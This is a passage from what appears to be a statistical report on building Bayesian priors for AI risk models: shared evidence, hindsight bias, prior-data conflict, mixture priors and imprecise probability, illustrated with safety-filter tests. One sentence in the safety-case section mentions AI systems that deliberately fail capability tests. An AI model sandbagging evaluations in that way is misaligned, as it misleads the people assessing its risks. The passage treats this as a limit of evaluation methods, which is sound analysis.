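Suppose three experts each started with a probability of 10% that criminals can complete an attack step, and each now says 25%, so each has seen evidence that tripled the odds. If all three read the same report, the combined probability is 25%, but if each saw a different, independent piece of evidence, the combined odds are 27 times the original ones and the probability is 75%. The analyst can't tell from the answers alone whether the experts saw the same evidence.

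Zeckhauser (1971), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, works out a case in which the amount of overlap is known. Two investigators report averages of n₁ and n₂ observations from the same normal distribution. They have m observations in common, but nobody can identify which. Together their averages are worth

effective sample size = n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ − 2m)/(n₁n₂ − m²)

If two investigators have samples of 30 and 40 observations, ten of them shared, their two averages together carry as much information as 54.5 independent observations. Adding the sample sizes gives 70, which counts the shared observations twice. Even 60, the number of distinct observations, is too high, because the analyst can't separate the shared observations from the rest using only the averages. The best estimate weights each average by the number of observations that only that investigator has, 20 for the first and 30 for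 the second. An investigator whose observations all appear in the other's sample therefore gets no weight.

Robert Clemen's 1987 paper *Combining Overlapping Information* applies this kind of reasoning to experts whose opinions depend on shared information, for both normally distributed and yes-or-no data. Shared information is one source of the correlated errors described earlier, and it is easier to investigate than most because the analyst can ask what each expert has read.

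The answers can be very useful. Suppose five experts have all read the same 20-trial evaluation, and each also has private experience equivalent to ten trials.

| Treatment of the five answers | Equivalent number of trials |
|---|---|
| Multiply them as if independent | 150 |
| Average them without separating the evaluation | 41 |
| Remove the evaluation from each and count it once | 70 |

Averaging the experts' answers wastes information because the evaluation makes up two-thirds of every answer, leaving too little weight for their private experience. An analyst who knows which evidence the experts have in common can recover the equivalent of 29 trials.

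SaferAI's simulation avoids the first of these errors because it draws one expert per run, so agreement among experts does not make the combined distribution narrower than their individual ones. The problem would return if an analyst updated all nine experts' distributions on a report that all nine had read.

### Asking experts to ignore a result

If an analyst asks experts what they would have thought without a particular result, there is little reason to trust the answer. Research on hindsight bias has found that people tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it.

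*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found nearly the same effect, a correlation of 0.17 or about 0.35 standard deviations, and called it small. It also found that the effect depended on how familiar people were with the task and could be unusually large for general-knowledge questions. These averages may therefore overstate the bias of experts working in their own field.

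Warning people about hindsight bias does not reliably remove it. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked whether a city should take precautions against a flood. About a quarter of the participants who did not know the outcome thought it should. Among those who knew a flood had happened, 57% judged the city negligent for not taking precautions. With an explicit instruction to avoid hindsight, the figure was 56%. Asking how the result could have turned out differently may work better. According to *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment*, the size of the bias varies with how easily the known outcome and its alternatives come to mind.

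Language models have a similar difficulty. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions had been settled before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers. The others were settled after all the training data ended. The models did much better on the first group, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. Human forecasters' early predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so a difference in difficulty does not explain the result.

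The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. If so, the AI incidents that matter most to a risk model may be the hardest for a simulated expert to ignore. Reading the model's reasoning is a poor check, because models trained to reason at length mentioned later events in only about 1% of their written explanations, yet had larger gaps than the others. An analyst can instead use a language model whose training data ended before the result came out and block its internet access, but an older model may be a worse forecaster.

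Hindsight also distorts comparisons between experts. The essay *Hindsight bias* points out that the test of a model is how much probability it gave to what happened. Suppose two experts started from the flat prior in the filter example, but only one has read the test report. The informed expert's Beta(2, 20) gives one miss in 20 a probability of 26%, while the other's flat prior gives it 4.8%. An analyst who weighted experts by how well they predicted the result would give the informed expert more than five times the weight because that expert had already seen it.

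### Keeping the evidence separate

The cleanest remedy is to collect estimates before anyone releases the results, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for the wet-lab trial. This can happen late in a study, as long as forecasters answer before they learn the results. Parry and colleagues write that Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, the last month of the trial. But nobody can schedule an elicitation just before an unexpected incident, and an estimate from a year earlier may describe AI systems that attackers no longer use.

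For other evidence, the analyst can keep a log of which results each expert knew, when they learned them, and whether they read the full report or only a headline. An evidence dossier makes this easier. Oakley and colleagues recommend giving all the experts the same summary of the evidence before they estimate, and letting them point out anything missing. The analyst can then treat everything in the dossier as used and update only on later results. But a log cannot show how much weight an expert gave a report, and experts may not remember where they learned something. A shared dossier also means the experts rely on more of the same information, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

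The analyst can also ask experts about a quantity that the data do not directly measure. In the medical case, this could be the share of patients alive at the end of the trial who will still be alive several years later. The trial data then determine the estimate of survival during the trial, and the experts supply the estimate for later years. For AI, the analyst could ask how well success in a cyber range carries over to real networks, and enter the cyber range result separately through the likelihood.

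Oakley and colleagues doubt that this makes the two sources fully independent, because a trend in the death rate late in the trial may also affect what experts expect afterwards. In AI, an expert who has watched a system do surprisingly well on a test may likewise have become more willing to believe that tests predict real attacks.

### Removing a result from an estimate

If an expert has already used a result x, the analyst can try to recover the earlier prior by dividing by the likelihood:

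p(θ) ∝ p(θ | x)/p(x | θ)

If an expert's estimate is a beta distribution, the analyst can remove evidence the expert has already seen by subtracting the counts. Removing one miss and 19 successful blocks from Beta(2, 20) leaves Beta(1, 1). Adding the same data back would only restore the expert's original distribution, so with a single expert the subtraction is useful mainly when the analyst wants to give the data a different weight, for example to allow for transfer error. With several experts, the analyst can subtract a shared result from each estimate and then count it once.

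The subtraction is sensitive to small differences in how the analyst reads the expert's judgment. If the analyst had read it as Beta(2.5, 22.5), with a mean of 10% instead of 9.1%, the recovered prior would have a mean of 30% instead of 50%. The subtraction can also produce an invalid prior with a negative parameter, as it would for an expert who has seen the test but holds Beta(2, 8). That expert evidently gave the test much less than full weight, perhaps because real attackers' requests differ from the testers'.

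Hypothetical results can help measure that weight. *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments* (2024), written for clinical trials, proposes inferring a prior from the conclusions an expert would draw from imagined data. Suppose an expert would estimate a failure rate of 10% after seeing one failure in 20 tests, and 20% after seeing five. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the two estimates differ by 4/(a + b + 20). That difference is 0.1, so a + b = 20 and the prior is Beta(3, 17), with a mean of 15%. A third imagined result would test whether the expert's answers follow Bayes' theorem. Experts may find it easier to imagine a different result than to forget the real one, but knowing the real one can still influence their answers.

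The analyst can also accept the expert's updated judgment without applying a formula. This avoids formal double counting and lets the expert allow for study flaws that the likelihood leaves out. However, the expert may overreact or underreact, and every new result requires another round of questions.

A calculation can still serve as a check. After experts have given their own survival estimates, Oakley and colleagues suggest showing them the range that would follow if the death rate stayed constant. In their example, between 4% and 23% would survive to 250 days. An expert who gives substantial probability to higher values should confirm that they expect the death rate to fall, or revise the estimate. An analyst could likewise show experts the attack rate that recent counts imply if nothing changes.

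### New evidence and partial overlap

Analysts who worry about double counting, which exaggerates what experts already know, can make the opposite mistake and ignore a new result because "the experts already knew". Experts may have expected a result without having seen it. If they expected a filter to miss about 9% of requests and a new test finds 9%, the estimate should stay the same but become more precise. Experts may also have seen an earlier test but not its repeat. If the repeat finds five misses in 20, an analyst who leaves the estimate at 9.1% instead of raising it to 17% could overlook that the filter has become worse.

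The analyst can ask whether the expert would have given a different estimate if the result had been different. If the expert gave the estimate before the result came out, they would not have, so the analyst should update on the result. If the expert had read the result but dismissed it as irrelevant, the analyst should find out why before using it.

A stricter version of the rule that Gentillon and colleagues applied to the owners of portable emergency equipment would forbid changing the prior after the data arrive. *Good if make prior after data instead of before*, a forum essay, accepts this in theory but argues that it often goes badly in practice, because real problems rarely reduce to true or false. If an incident reveals a pathway that the risk model left out, the analyst has to add it. But an analyst who sets the pathway's prior high because of the incident, and then updates on the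 incident, counts it twice. To avoid this, the analyst can base the prior on base rates from other incidents.

Often only some of the experts have seen the result. In a simulation that draws one expert per run, the analyst can update the distributions of the experts who had not seen it and leave the others unchanged. If four of nine experts had read a report, for example, the analyst would update the other five. The experts' weights should stay equal, because only some of them made their predictions without knowing the result.

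When one expert has used part of a result, the analyst should add only the unused part:

Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + fk, b + f(n − k))

This is the power prior described earlier, with k failures in n trials and a power of f, the fraction of the evidence that the expert has not used. If the expert saw the first 12 of the 20 filter tests, the analyst adds the actual results of the other eight. If nobody can separate the results of those eight from the rest, f is 0.4 and the single miss counts as 0.4 of a miss. An expert who saw all 20 tests but gave them half weight has left half the evidence unused. The analyst should add that half only if the expert had no good reason to discount the tests.

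The value of f will often be a guess, so it helps to calculate the estimate at both extremes. For an expert who holds Beta(2, 20) and may or may not have seen the test, the estimate is 9.1% if f is 0 and 7.1% if f is 1. If both estimates lead to the same decision, the analyst doesn't need to work out how much the expert knew. If they don't, the safer choice for a hazard is usually to report the wider distribution until someone runs a new test.

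## When the prior outweighs the data

An expert who has never seen a test result can still hold a prior so firm that new results barely change it. Suppose an expert judges that a safety filter misses 2% of dangerous requests, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A beta distribution with this mean and spread is roughly Beta(4, 196), which carries as much weight as 200 trials. If testers then send 20 dangerous requests and the filter misses three of them (15%), the estimate rises only to 3.2%.

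### Counting a prior in trials

The effective prior sample size is the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. For Beta(a, b) it is a + b, because n trials increase that sum by n. Writing n₀ for a + b, the posterior mean after k failures in n trials is

posterior mean = w × k/n + (1 − w) × a/n₀  where w = n/(n + n₀)

An analyst can find n₀ from an expert's mean p and standard deviation s. The variance of a beta distribution is p(1 − p)/(n₀ + 1), as *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* sets out, so n₀ = p(1 − p)/s² − 1. For the filter this gives 195. Three experts who all say 2% can respond very differently to the same 20 trials:

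| Prior is worth | Weight on the 20 trials | Mean after 0 misses | Mean after 3 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trials | 50% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| 200 trials | 9% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| 2,000 trials | 1% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

A Gamma(α, β) prior on an event rate has an equivalent exposure of β. In an NRC training example, the industry prior for loss of outside power is Gamma(1.58, 43.96), which is equivalent to about 44 years of observation.

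A prior with a large exposure can look better founded than it is. This one is equivalent to only 1.58 events, and the number of events determines how precisely a rare rate can be known. Likewise, Beta(4, 196) is equivalent to four misses in 200 trials. Three new misses nearly double the number of misses, so they raise the estimate by more than half even though the prior keeps 91% of the weight.

*Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior* (Morita, Thall and Müller, 2008) extends the idea to priors with no such formula. The analyst starts with a very vague prior that has the same mean as the real one and imagines updating it on m observations. As m grows, the posterior becomes more concentrated, so the logarithm of its density curves more sharply. The effective sample size is the m at which this curvature, measured at the prior mean, matches that of the real prior. For a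 beta prior, this again gives a + b.

Morita and colleagues' main example is a trial of two cancer drugs in combination. The prior for the drugs' joint effect had six parameters and an overall effective sample size of 1.5 patients, but the parts describing each drug alone were equivalent to 547 and 757 patients. They suggest showing such numbers to the clinician who supplied the prior. A clinician whose opinion came from earlier trials with about 100 patients per drug would have good reason to revise the prior.

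Outside the simple cases, different definitions of a prior's effective sample size can give very different values. Neuenschwander and colleagues, in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019), require that n further observations increase the effective sample size by exactly n on average. The definition they propose to meet this condition averages, over the whole prior, the ratio of the prior's information to that of one observation. For the 1975 lognormal prior on small pipe breaks, it gives about 1,360 reactor-years, while matching the curvature at the mean gives about 190. Both are below the 2,102 accident-free years that later updated this prior, so the data outweigh the prior under either definition, but with 500 years of data the answer would depend on the definition.

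### Testing for prior-data conflict

A prior-data conflict exists when the data would have been very surprising under the prior. To check for one, the analyst calculates the probability of each possible result under the prior. With a Beta(4, 196) prior, the probabilities of zero, one and two misses in 20 trials are 68%, 25% and 5.6%. The probability of three or more is only 1.1%, so seeing that many would suggest that the prior or the test needs rechecking.

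The statistician George Box proposed a check of this kind in 1980. It compares the data with what the prior and the likelihood together predict, so a surprising result could mean that either one is wrong. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) checks the two separately. It shows that only the part of the data that determines the likelihood is evidence about the prior. In the filter example, that part is the number of misses. The order of the misses is evidence about whether the trials were independent, which Evans and Moshonov would check first. If all three misses came from rewordings of one request, the binomial likelihood is wrong and the 1.1% means little.

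Checking whether the observed 15% lies within the prior greatly exaggerates the conflict, because it ignores the sampling variation in 20 requests. Beta(4, 196) gives a true miss rate of 15% or more a probability of about one in 14 billion, but a filter with a true miss rate of only 4% would still miss three or more of 20 requests about 4.4% of the time. The calculation with predicted counts allows for this variation.

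Some statisticians see no need to check a prior for conflict with the data when it expresses someone's sincere belief, because surprising data need not make that person abandon the belief. Evans and Moshonov reply that readers who rely on the result should still know about the conflict. Their reply applies especially to risk models, whose users seldom share the expert's belief.

The NRC handbook applies the check to the prior for small pipe breaks. The probability of no accident in 2,102 reactor-years, averaged over that prior, is 0.245, so the record does not conflict with the prior. The record still lowered the mean nearly eightfold, because data can be informative without being surprising. The gamma prior with the same mean and variance, which led to an implausible lower tail, would also have passed, with a probability of 0.56. Passing the check is therefore not evidence that a prior has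 a sensible shape.

### Why sparse data rarely reveal a conflict

With 20 trials and the usual 5% cut-off, only three or more misses would count as a conflict with the Beta(4, 196) prior. If the filter's true miss rate is 10%, five times the expert's estimate, testers have a 32% chance of seeing at least three misses. If the true rate is 15%, the chance is 60%.

With 20 trials, the test has no power to show that the expert was too pessimistic. Even a filter that never misses anything would only produce 20 clean trials, and the prior gave that result a 68% chance. A clean record would need about 220 trials to be surprising at the 5% level.

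Evans and Jang (2011), in *A limit result for the prior predictive*, prove that as data accumulate, the calculated probability approaches a measure of how surprising the true value is under the prior. With only 20 trials, random variation in the count hides most errors in the prior, so an analyst should not report "no conflict detected" as validation of the expert.

Vague priors almost always pass a check for conflict with the data. A uniform prior on the miss rate gives every count from 0 to 20 the same probability, so no result can conflict with it. When a risk model has many nodes, false alarms are likely. If 100 expert priors are all well calibrated and each has a 1.1% chance of producing a result this surprising, there is a 67% chance that at least one will appear to conflict with the data.

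### Priors that give way

An analyst can choose a prior that keeps the estimate close to the expert's when the data roughly agree with it, and that has less influence when they do not. A heavy-tailed prior, such as the Cauchy distribution on the log-odds mentioned earlier, loses influence gradually as the disagreement grows.

A robust mixture prior explicitly allows for error in an informative prior by combining it with a vague one. Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed it in 2014 for clinical trials that borrow data from earlier ones. According to *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, the weight on the vague prior corresponds to the probability that the earlier data conflict with the new trial.

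For the filter, an analyst might put 90% of the weight on Beta(4, 196) and 10% on the uniform Beta(1, 1). The data update both parts by the usual rule, and they also update the weights, in proportion to how well each part predicted the result. The expert's prior gave exactly three misses a probability of 0.95%. The uniform prior gave it 1/21, or 4.8%, so

weight on the vague part = (0.1 × 4.8%)/(0.1 × 4.8% + 0.9 × 0.95%) = 36%

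The two parts now have means of 18% and 3.2%, and the combined mean is 8.6%. With no misses, the weight on the vague part would have fallen below 1%, and the mean would have been 1.8%, the same as with the expert's prior alone.

The table compares the options. The last column gives the number of misses in 20 that would leave the estimate above 5%, the level at which a developer might withdraw the filter.

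| Prior | Mean before the test | After 0 misses | After 3 misses | Misses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's Beta(4, 196) | 2.0% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 8 |
| Cauchy on the log-odds, same middle half | about 5% | 1.7% | 8.6% | 3 |
| 90% expert, 10% uniform | 6.8% | 1.8% | 8.6% | 3 |
| 90% expert, 10% constrained | 2.0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 4 |
| Constrained alone (expert's spread discarded) | 2.0% | 1.1% | 7.8% | 2 |

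The second column shows a drawback of adding a uniform distribution to the prior. Its mean is 50%, so giving it 10% of the weight more than triples the expected miss rate before anyone has run a test. The effect is small in a medical trial where about half the patients respond to treatment, but large for rare failures. A vague part centred on the expert's own mean, such as the constrained prior, avoids this problem, but then the data change the estimate less.

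The constrained prior alone responds most to misses but, as in the earlier example of an attack step, it also responds most to good news. The mixtures respond strongly only to bad news, which is usually what a safety analyst wants.

The choice of weight is hard to defend. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* notes that it depends on the investigators' confidence that the old data are relevant. The estimate after three misses is 3.9% if the vague part starts with 1% of the weight and 15.7% if it starts with 50%. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* addresses this by varying the weight on adult data from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 when estimating the effect of the drug mepolizumab in adolescents. An analyst can do the same for a node and report the weight at which the decision changes.

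The mean of a mixture can also mislead. After three misses, the analyst thinks the miss rate is probably around 3% but may well be around 18%. The mean, 8.6%, describes neither possibility well. It is the right number for calculating expected loss, but a reader should also see the two parts of the mixture.

Any of these changes is easier to justify if the analyst plans it before seeing the data. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes preparing a series of weaker priors in advance, then moving along it until the conflict disappears. The owners of portable emergency equipment had made their change after seeing the data.

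### How much failure-free testing can support

Dominance by the prior is hard to avoid when the claim is that a system almost never fails. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what an observer can conclude after software runs for t₀ hours without a failure. If the prior for the failure rate is Gamma(a, b), then

P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

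Setting the prior's parameters to a = 1 and b = 0 represents an observer with no prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer gives the software a probability of exactly one half of surviving another t₀ hours. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 114,000 years, to give even odds of another billion.

A strong prior can shorten the test, but then most of the support for the claim comes from the prior. With a = 1, the median time to the next failure is b + t₀, where t₀ is the test time. If the requirement is a median of a million hours and the developer can test for only a thousand, b has to be 999,000. The observer must therefore believe before the test starts that the median is 999,000 hours.

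Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify such a strong prior and found none that was sufficient. A good record with earlier products, for example, is not enough. If a development method has produced ten highly reliable systems out of ten, an observer who started with a uniform prior should give the eleventh an 11/12 chance, or 92%, of being highly reliable. That probability is good for a commercial project but far too low for an aircraft. The calculation also assumes that the eleventh system resembles the others, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between software projects.

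Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive as testing continues. In one military-style command and control system, the total testing time between the 40th and the 130th failure grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing one improves reliability only slightly.

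The same arithmetic applies to widely used AI systems. Suppose an AI system completes 10,000 test conversations without a dangerous answer, and users will have a million similar conversations. With a uniform prior, the probability that none of the million will produce a dangerous answer is about 1%. With the Jeffreys prior, it is about 10%. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the choice of prior, though both priors supposedly represent ignorance.

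Both figures also depend on the assumption that users' conversations resemble the tests. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who cannot justify a complete prior may still be able to justify a few probabilities. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only those probabilities and reports the least favourable result across all priors consistent with them.

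*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, partly because the developers had to meet a strict safety standard. Suppose the assessor states nothing else and wants to claim that the system fails on at most one demand in 100. After n demands without failure, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.001 and the other 10% just above 0.01. The confidence in the claim is then at least

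0.9 × 0.999ⁿ/(0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

Confidence is 90% before testing, 96% after 100 failure-free demands and 99% after 300. The assessor has proved that these figures hold for every prior that fits the stated belief.

However, no amount of testing raises the guaranteed confidence in the original bound of 0.001. The remaining 10% could lie just above 0.001, where failure-free tests cannot distinguish it from the other 90%. A single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence in either bound to zero, because the stated belief allows the 90% to sit at a failure probability of exactly zero, which one failure rules out. To avoid this, the assessor also has to state how likely it is that the system is very good but imperfect.

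Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the least favourable prior for claims about future demands, given any number of probability statements about the failure rate. They compare it with a uniform prior for an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that the next 46 demands will succeed. The conservative assessor states only three probabilities, all taken from the uniform prior: that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000.

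| Failures seen | Total demands needed, uniform prior | Total demands needed, conservative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The uniform prior's smooth shape, which nobody had deliberately chosen, was therefore doing the work of about 42,000 clean demands.

Salako and Muhammad stress that the method is conservative only for a particular claim, likelihood and set of beliefs. A prior that is least favourable for one claim may not be for another. Their calculation also assumes independent demands, and they cite earlier conservative analyses where small departures from independence had a significant effect. The least favourable prior usually puts all its probability on a few values, which reflects nobody's real opinion, so its output is a guarantee rather than a best estimate. Multiplying such guarantees across the nodes of a risk model would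 exaggerate the total, just as multiplying upper bounds does.

### Safety cases for AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The paper examines what frontier AI developers could learn from industries like this one, including ways to assess confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies one established method, Assurance 2.0, and discusses how to combine confidence in the parts of an argument into confidence in its main claim. No published safety case for a frontier AI system appears to use conservative Bayesian inference yet.

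The method would suit an inability argument, which claims that an AI system lacks the ability to cause a given harm. The evidence is usually a run of failed attempts. If testers fail 50 times and the prior is uniform, there is a 9% chance that 500 similar attempts by attackers would all fail. A developer who claims a much higher chance is relying on other knowledge, such as that the system also fails at easier versions of the task. Stating that knowledge as one or two probabilities would let a reviewer see how much the conclusion depends on it. But a prior on the success rate doesn't by itself cover systems that deliberately fail tests or improve after more training, so the conclusion would still need an allowance for these.

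### When a prior should resist

A prior can rightly outweigh the data. If Beta(4, 196) summarises 200 real tests of closely similar filters, then 20 more tests should count for about a tenth as much. An analyst who abandoned this prior after three misses in those 20 tests would discard good evidence because of a result at least as bad as chance produces in about one in 90 batches of 20 tests.

The argument against letting the prior dominate is that most experts have no such tests to support their estimates. An expert who says "2%, give or take one point" may have chosen a range that sounded reasonable, without realising that it carries as much weight as 200 trials. Experts are also often overconfident, and even real tests may deserve little weight if they were run on last year's filter. Littlewood and Strigini accept strong priors only if they have a scientific foundation. Morita and colleagues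 similarly consider an informative prior desirable if it comes from an expert in the field, but say that a prior chosen for convenience should not dominate ten observations.

Asking the expert about imagined results, as described earlier, can show which situation applies. If three misses in 20 would raise their estimate from 2% to 10%, their prior should carry the weight of only about a dozen trials, and Beta(4, 196) overstates their confidence. If they would move only to 3% and can say which earlier systems justify that, the strong prior is probably right. If they would move only to 3% but cannot give a reason, there is a good argument for using a mixture prior.

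### Reporting a prior-dominated result

A posterior on its own hides any disagreement between the expert and the data. For three misses in 20, the analyst can report all three sources of the estimate together:

| | Prior | Data alone | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 200 (equivalent) | 20 | 220 |
| Estimate | 2.0% | 15% | 3.2% |
| 90% interval | 0.7% to 3.9% | 4.2% to 34% | 1.5% to 5.3% |

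The prior and data intervals do not overlap, and the posterior interval lies mostly between the two estimates. A reader who saw only "3.2%, with a 90% interval from 1.5% to 5.3%" would think the prior and the data agreed much more than they do.

The report should also specify what data would change the decision, preferably before anyone collects them. With the expert's prior, the developer would withdraw the filter only after eight misses in 20. Even if the true miss rate were 15%, that would happen in fewer than one test in 100, so the planned test would rarely change the decision. At that miss rate, the estimate would take about 60 trials to reach 5%. The developer can then decide whether to pay for a longer test or ask the expert to justify the prior.

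## Updating a set of priors instead of one

In conservative Bayesian inference, an analyst considers every prior that fits an assessor's stated beliefs but reports only the least favourable result. The analyst can instead report both the least and the most favourable results. This is useful when experts disagree widely, as they did about the risk of a major outbreak, or when nobody can justify any particular prior.

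This approach is based on the theory of imprecise probability, which represents uncertainty with a set of distributions. An event's lower probability is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. If three experts put the chance that a safety filter misses the next dangerous request at 1%, 2% and 10%, the lower probability of a miss is 1% and the upper probability is 10%. The probability that the filter blocks the request then ranges from 90% to 99%.

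When data arrive, the analyst updates every prior in the set with Bayes' theorem and takes the lowest and highest results. The statistician Peter Walley, who set out the theory in a 1991 book, called this the generalised Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions.

A single prior, however wide, gives one exact probability that the filter will miss the first request, whereas a set of priors can give a range. A uniform prior on the filter's miss rate represents great uncertainty about the rate, but it makes that probability exactly 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the filter has no reason to prefer 50% to 5%.

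### Walley's imprecise beta model

Walley proposed a set for analysts who have no prior information about a probability. It contains every beta prior that is worth s trials, whatever its mean. If t is the prior mean, the posterior mean after x events in n trials is (x + st)/(n + s). Letting t run from 0 to 1 gives the bounds:

lower = x/(n + s)  upper = (x + s)/(n + s)

With s = 2, a filter that misses none of 20 requests has a probability between 0 and 9.1% of missing the next one. After three misses in 20, the range is 13.6% to 22.7%. These are bounds on the posterior mean, so the true miss rate may well lie outside them. The most pessimistic posterior after zero misses in 20 is Beta(2, 20), whose 95th percentile is 21%.

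The number s works like s extra trials with unknown results. The lower bound is the miss rate if all of them were blocked requests, and the upper bound is the rate if all were misses. After n trials, the width of the range is s/(n + s), so the first s trials halve it. Analysts usually set s to 2, although statisticians dispute this choice. With s = 1, the upper bound after 20 clean trials would be 4.8% instead of 9.1%. If the developer withdraws the filter at 5%, the choice of s could determine whether it is withdrawn.

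In 1996, Walley extended the model to several categories with the Dirichlet distribution, a generalisation of the beta. His example, which *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) also uses, is a bag of coloured marbles. Six draws give three blue marbles, two green and one red. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next marble is red is 25% if the analyst distinguishes only red from other colours, 22% with three colours and 12.5% with ten. Walley's model with s = 2 gives a range of 12.5% to 37.5% in every case. This helps when analysts building a risk model cannot agree on how many kinds of attack to list. *Learning from multinomial data* (Coolen and Augustin) offers an alternative that assumes nothing about the number of categories.

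### Why total ignorance can prevent learning

The lower bound is zero after 20 clean trials and would still be zero after a million, because the set includes priors with means arbitrarily close to zero and clean trials don't raise those means. Only a miss can raise the lower bound. The upper bound does fall, so the analyst still learns that the filter does not miss very often.

Even this much learning depends on fixing s. If the set included priors of unlimited strength, some would be too strong for any given amount of data to move much, and the range would stay at 0 to 1. A similar problem affects simple hypotheses, such as that a network has a hidden flaw. If a test result is 20 times as likely with the flaw as without it, a prior range of 1% to 99% becomes 17% to 99.95%, but a range of 0 to 1 does not change.

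Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted it as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and pointed out that priors close to ignorance can still give reasonable results. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem is more general. According to *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, escaping it appears to require beliefs that go beyond the evidence. This is a serious objection for a philosopher who wants beliefs to reflect only evidence, but a risk analyst can accept such a belief and state it as an assumption, for example that the chance of a flaw is at least 1%.

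Recording errors make total ignorance even less practical. Suppose an automated grader occasionally confuses misses with blocked requests. An analyst whose prior is concentrated near 0 can then attribute three recorded misses to grading errors, and an analyst whose prior is concentrated near 1 can do the same with the blocked requests. The range for the true miss rate therefore stays at 0 to 1, no matter how rare the errors are or how long the test runs. Keeping the prior means away from 0 and 1 avoids this.

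### Sets that widen under conflict

Suppose experts put the filter's miss rate between 1% and 4%, and each prior in the set carries as much weight as 200 trials. After 20 trials, the range of estimates is 2.7 percentage points wide, whatever the result. Six misses in 20 is far more than any of the experts expected, yet the range would be no wider than after a test with no misses.

In 2009, Gero Walter and Thomas Augustin proposed letting the strength of the prior vary as well as its mean. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, give the width of the resulting range. With L and H for the lowest and highest strengths and r for the width of the range of prior means, it is

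width = Hr/(H + n) + d × n(H − L)/((L + n)(H + n))

Here d is the distance from the observed fraction to the nearest prior mean, or zero if the fraction lies within the prior range. The table shows the effect of letting the strength run from 20 to 200 trials.

| Misses in 20 | Strength fixed at 200 | Strength from 20 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% to 3.6% | 0.5% to 3.6% |
| 3 | 2.3% to 5.0% | 2.3% to 9.5% |
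| 6 | 3.6% to 6.4% | 3.6% to 17% |

After six misses, the lower end of the range comes from a prior strong enough to outweigh the data, and the upper end comes from a weaker one that yields to them. The answer therefore depends on how much the experts should be trusted.

However, the formula does not account for sampling variation. In 20 trials the observed fraction can be 0% or 5% but nothing in between, so every possible result lies outside the experts' range and widens the set a little. Even a clean record widens it, although that is the most likely result under all these priors.

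Walter and Coolen also propose a boat-shaped set of parameters, which gives a narrower range when the data agree closely with the prior but is more complicated to specify. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) and *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) apply Walter and Augustin's simpler sets to the reliability of systems with many components.

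### Common-cause failures

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several redundant components at once, as the tsunami did to the generators at Fukushima. Such events are rare, so estimates of their frequency depend heavily on the prior. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) considers a system of four redundant components with 36 recorded failure events. One component failed in 35 of them and two failed in the other. The table shows the estimated share of events that involve each number of components.

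| Components failing | Prior mean | Posterior, s = 2 | Posterior, s = 10 | Posterior, uniform prior | Range, s from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97.1% | 96.7% | 90% | 96.7% to 97.2% |
| 2 | 3% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5% | 2.78% to 2.83% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.08% | 0.33% | 2.5% | 0.04% to 0.33% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.11% | 2.5% | 0.01% to 0.11% |

The s = 10 column uses a version of the constrained noninformative prior. For events that never occurred, the single-prior estimates differ by a factor of about 30 for three components and nearly 100 for four. Troffaes and colleagues consider the estimates with s = 2 far too low and recommend using a range for s.

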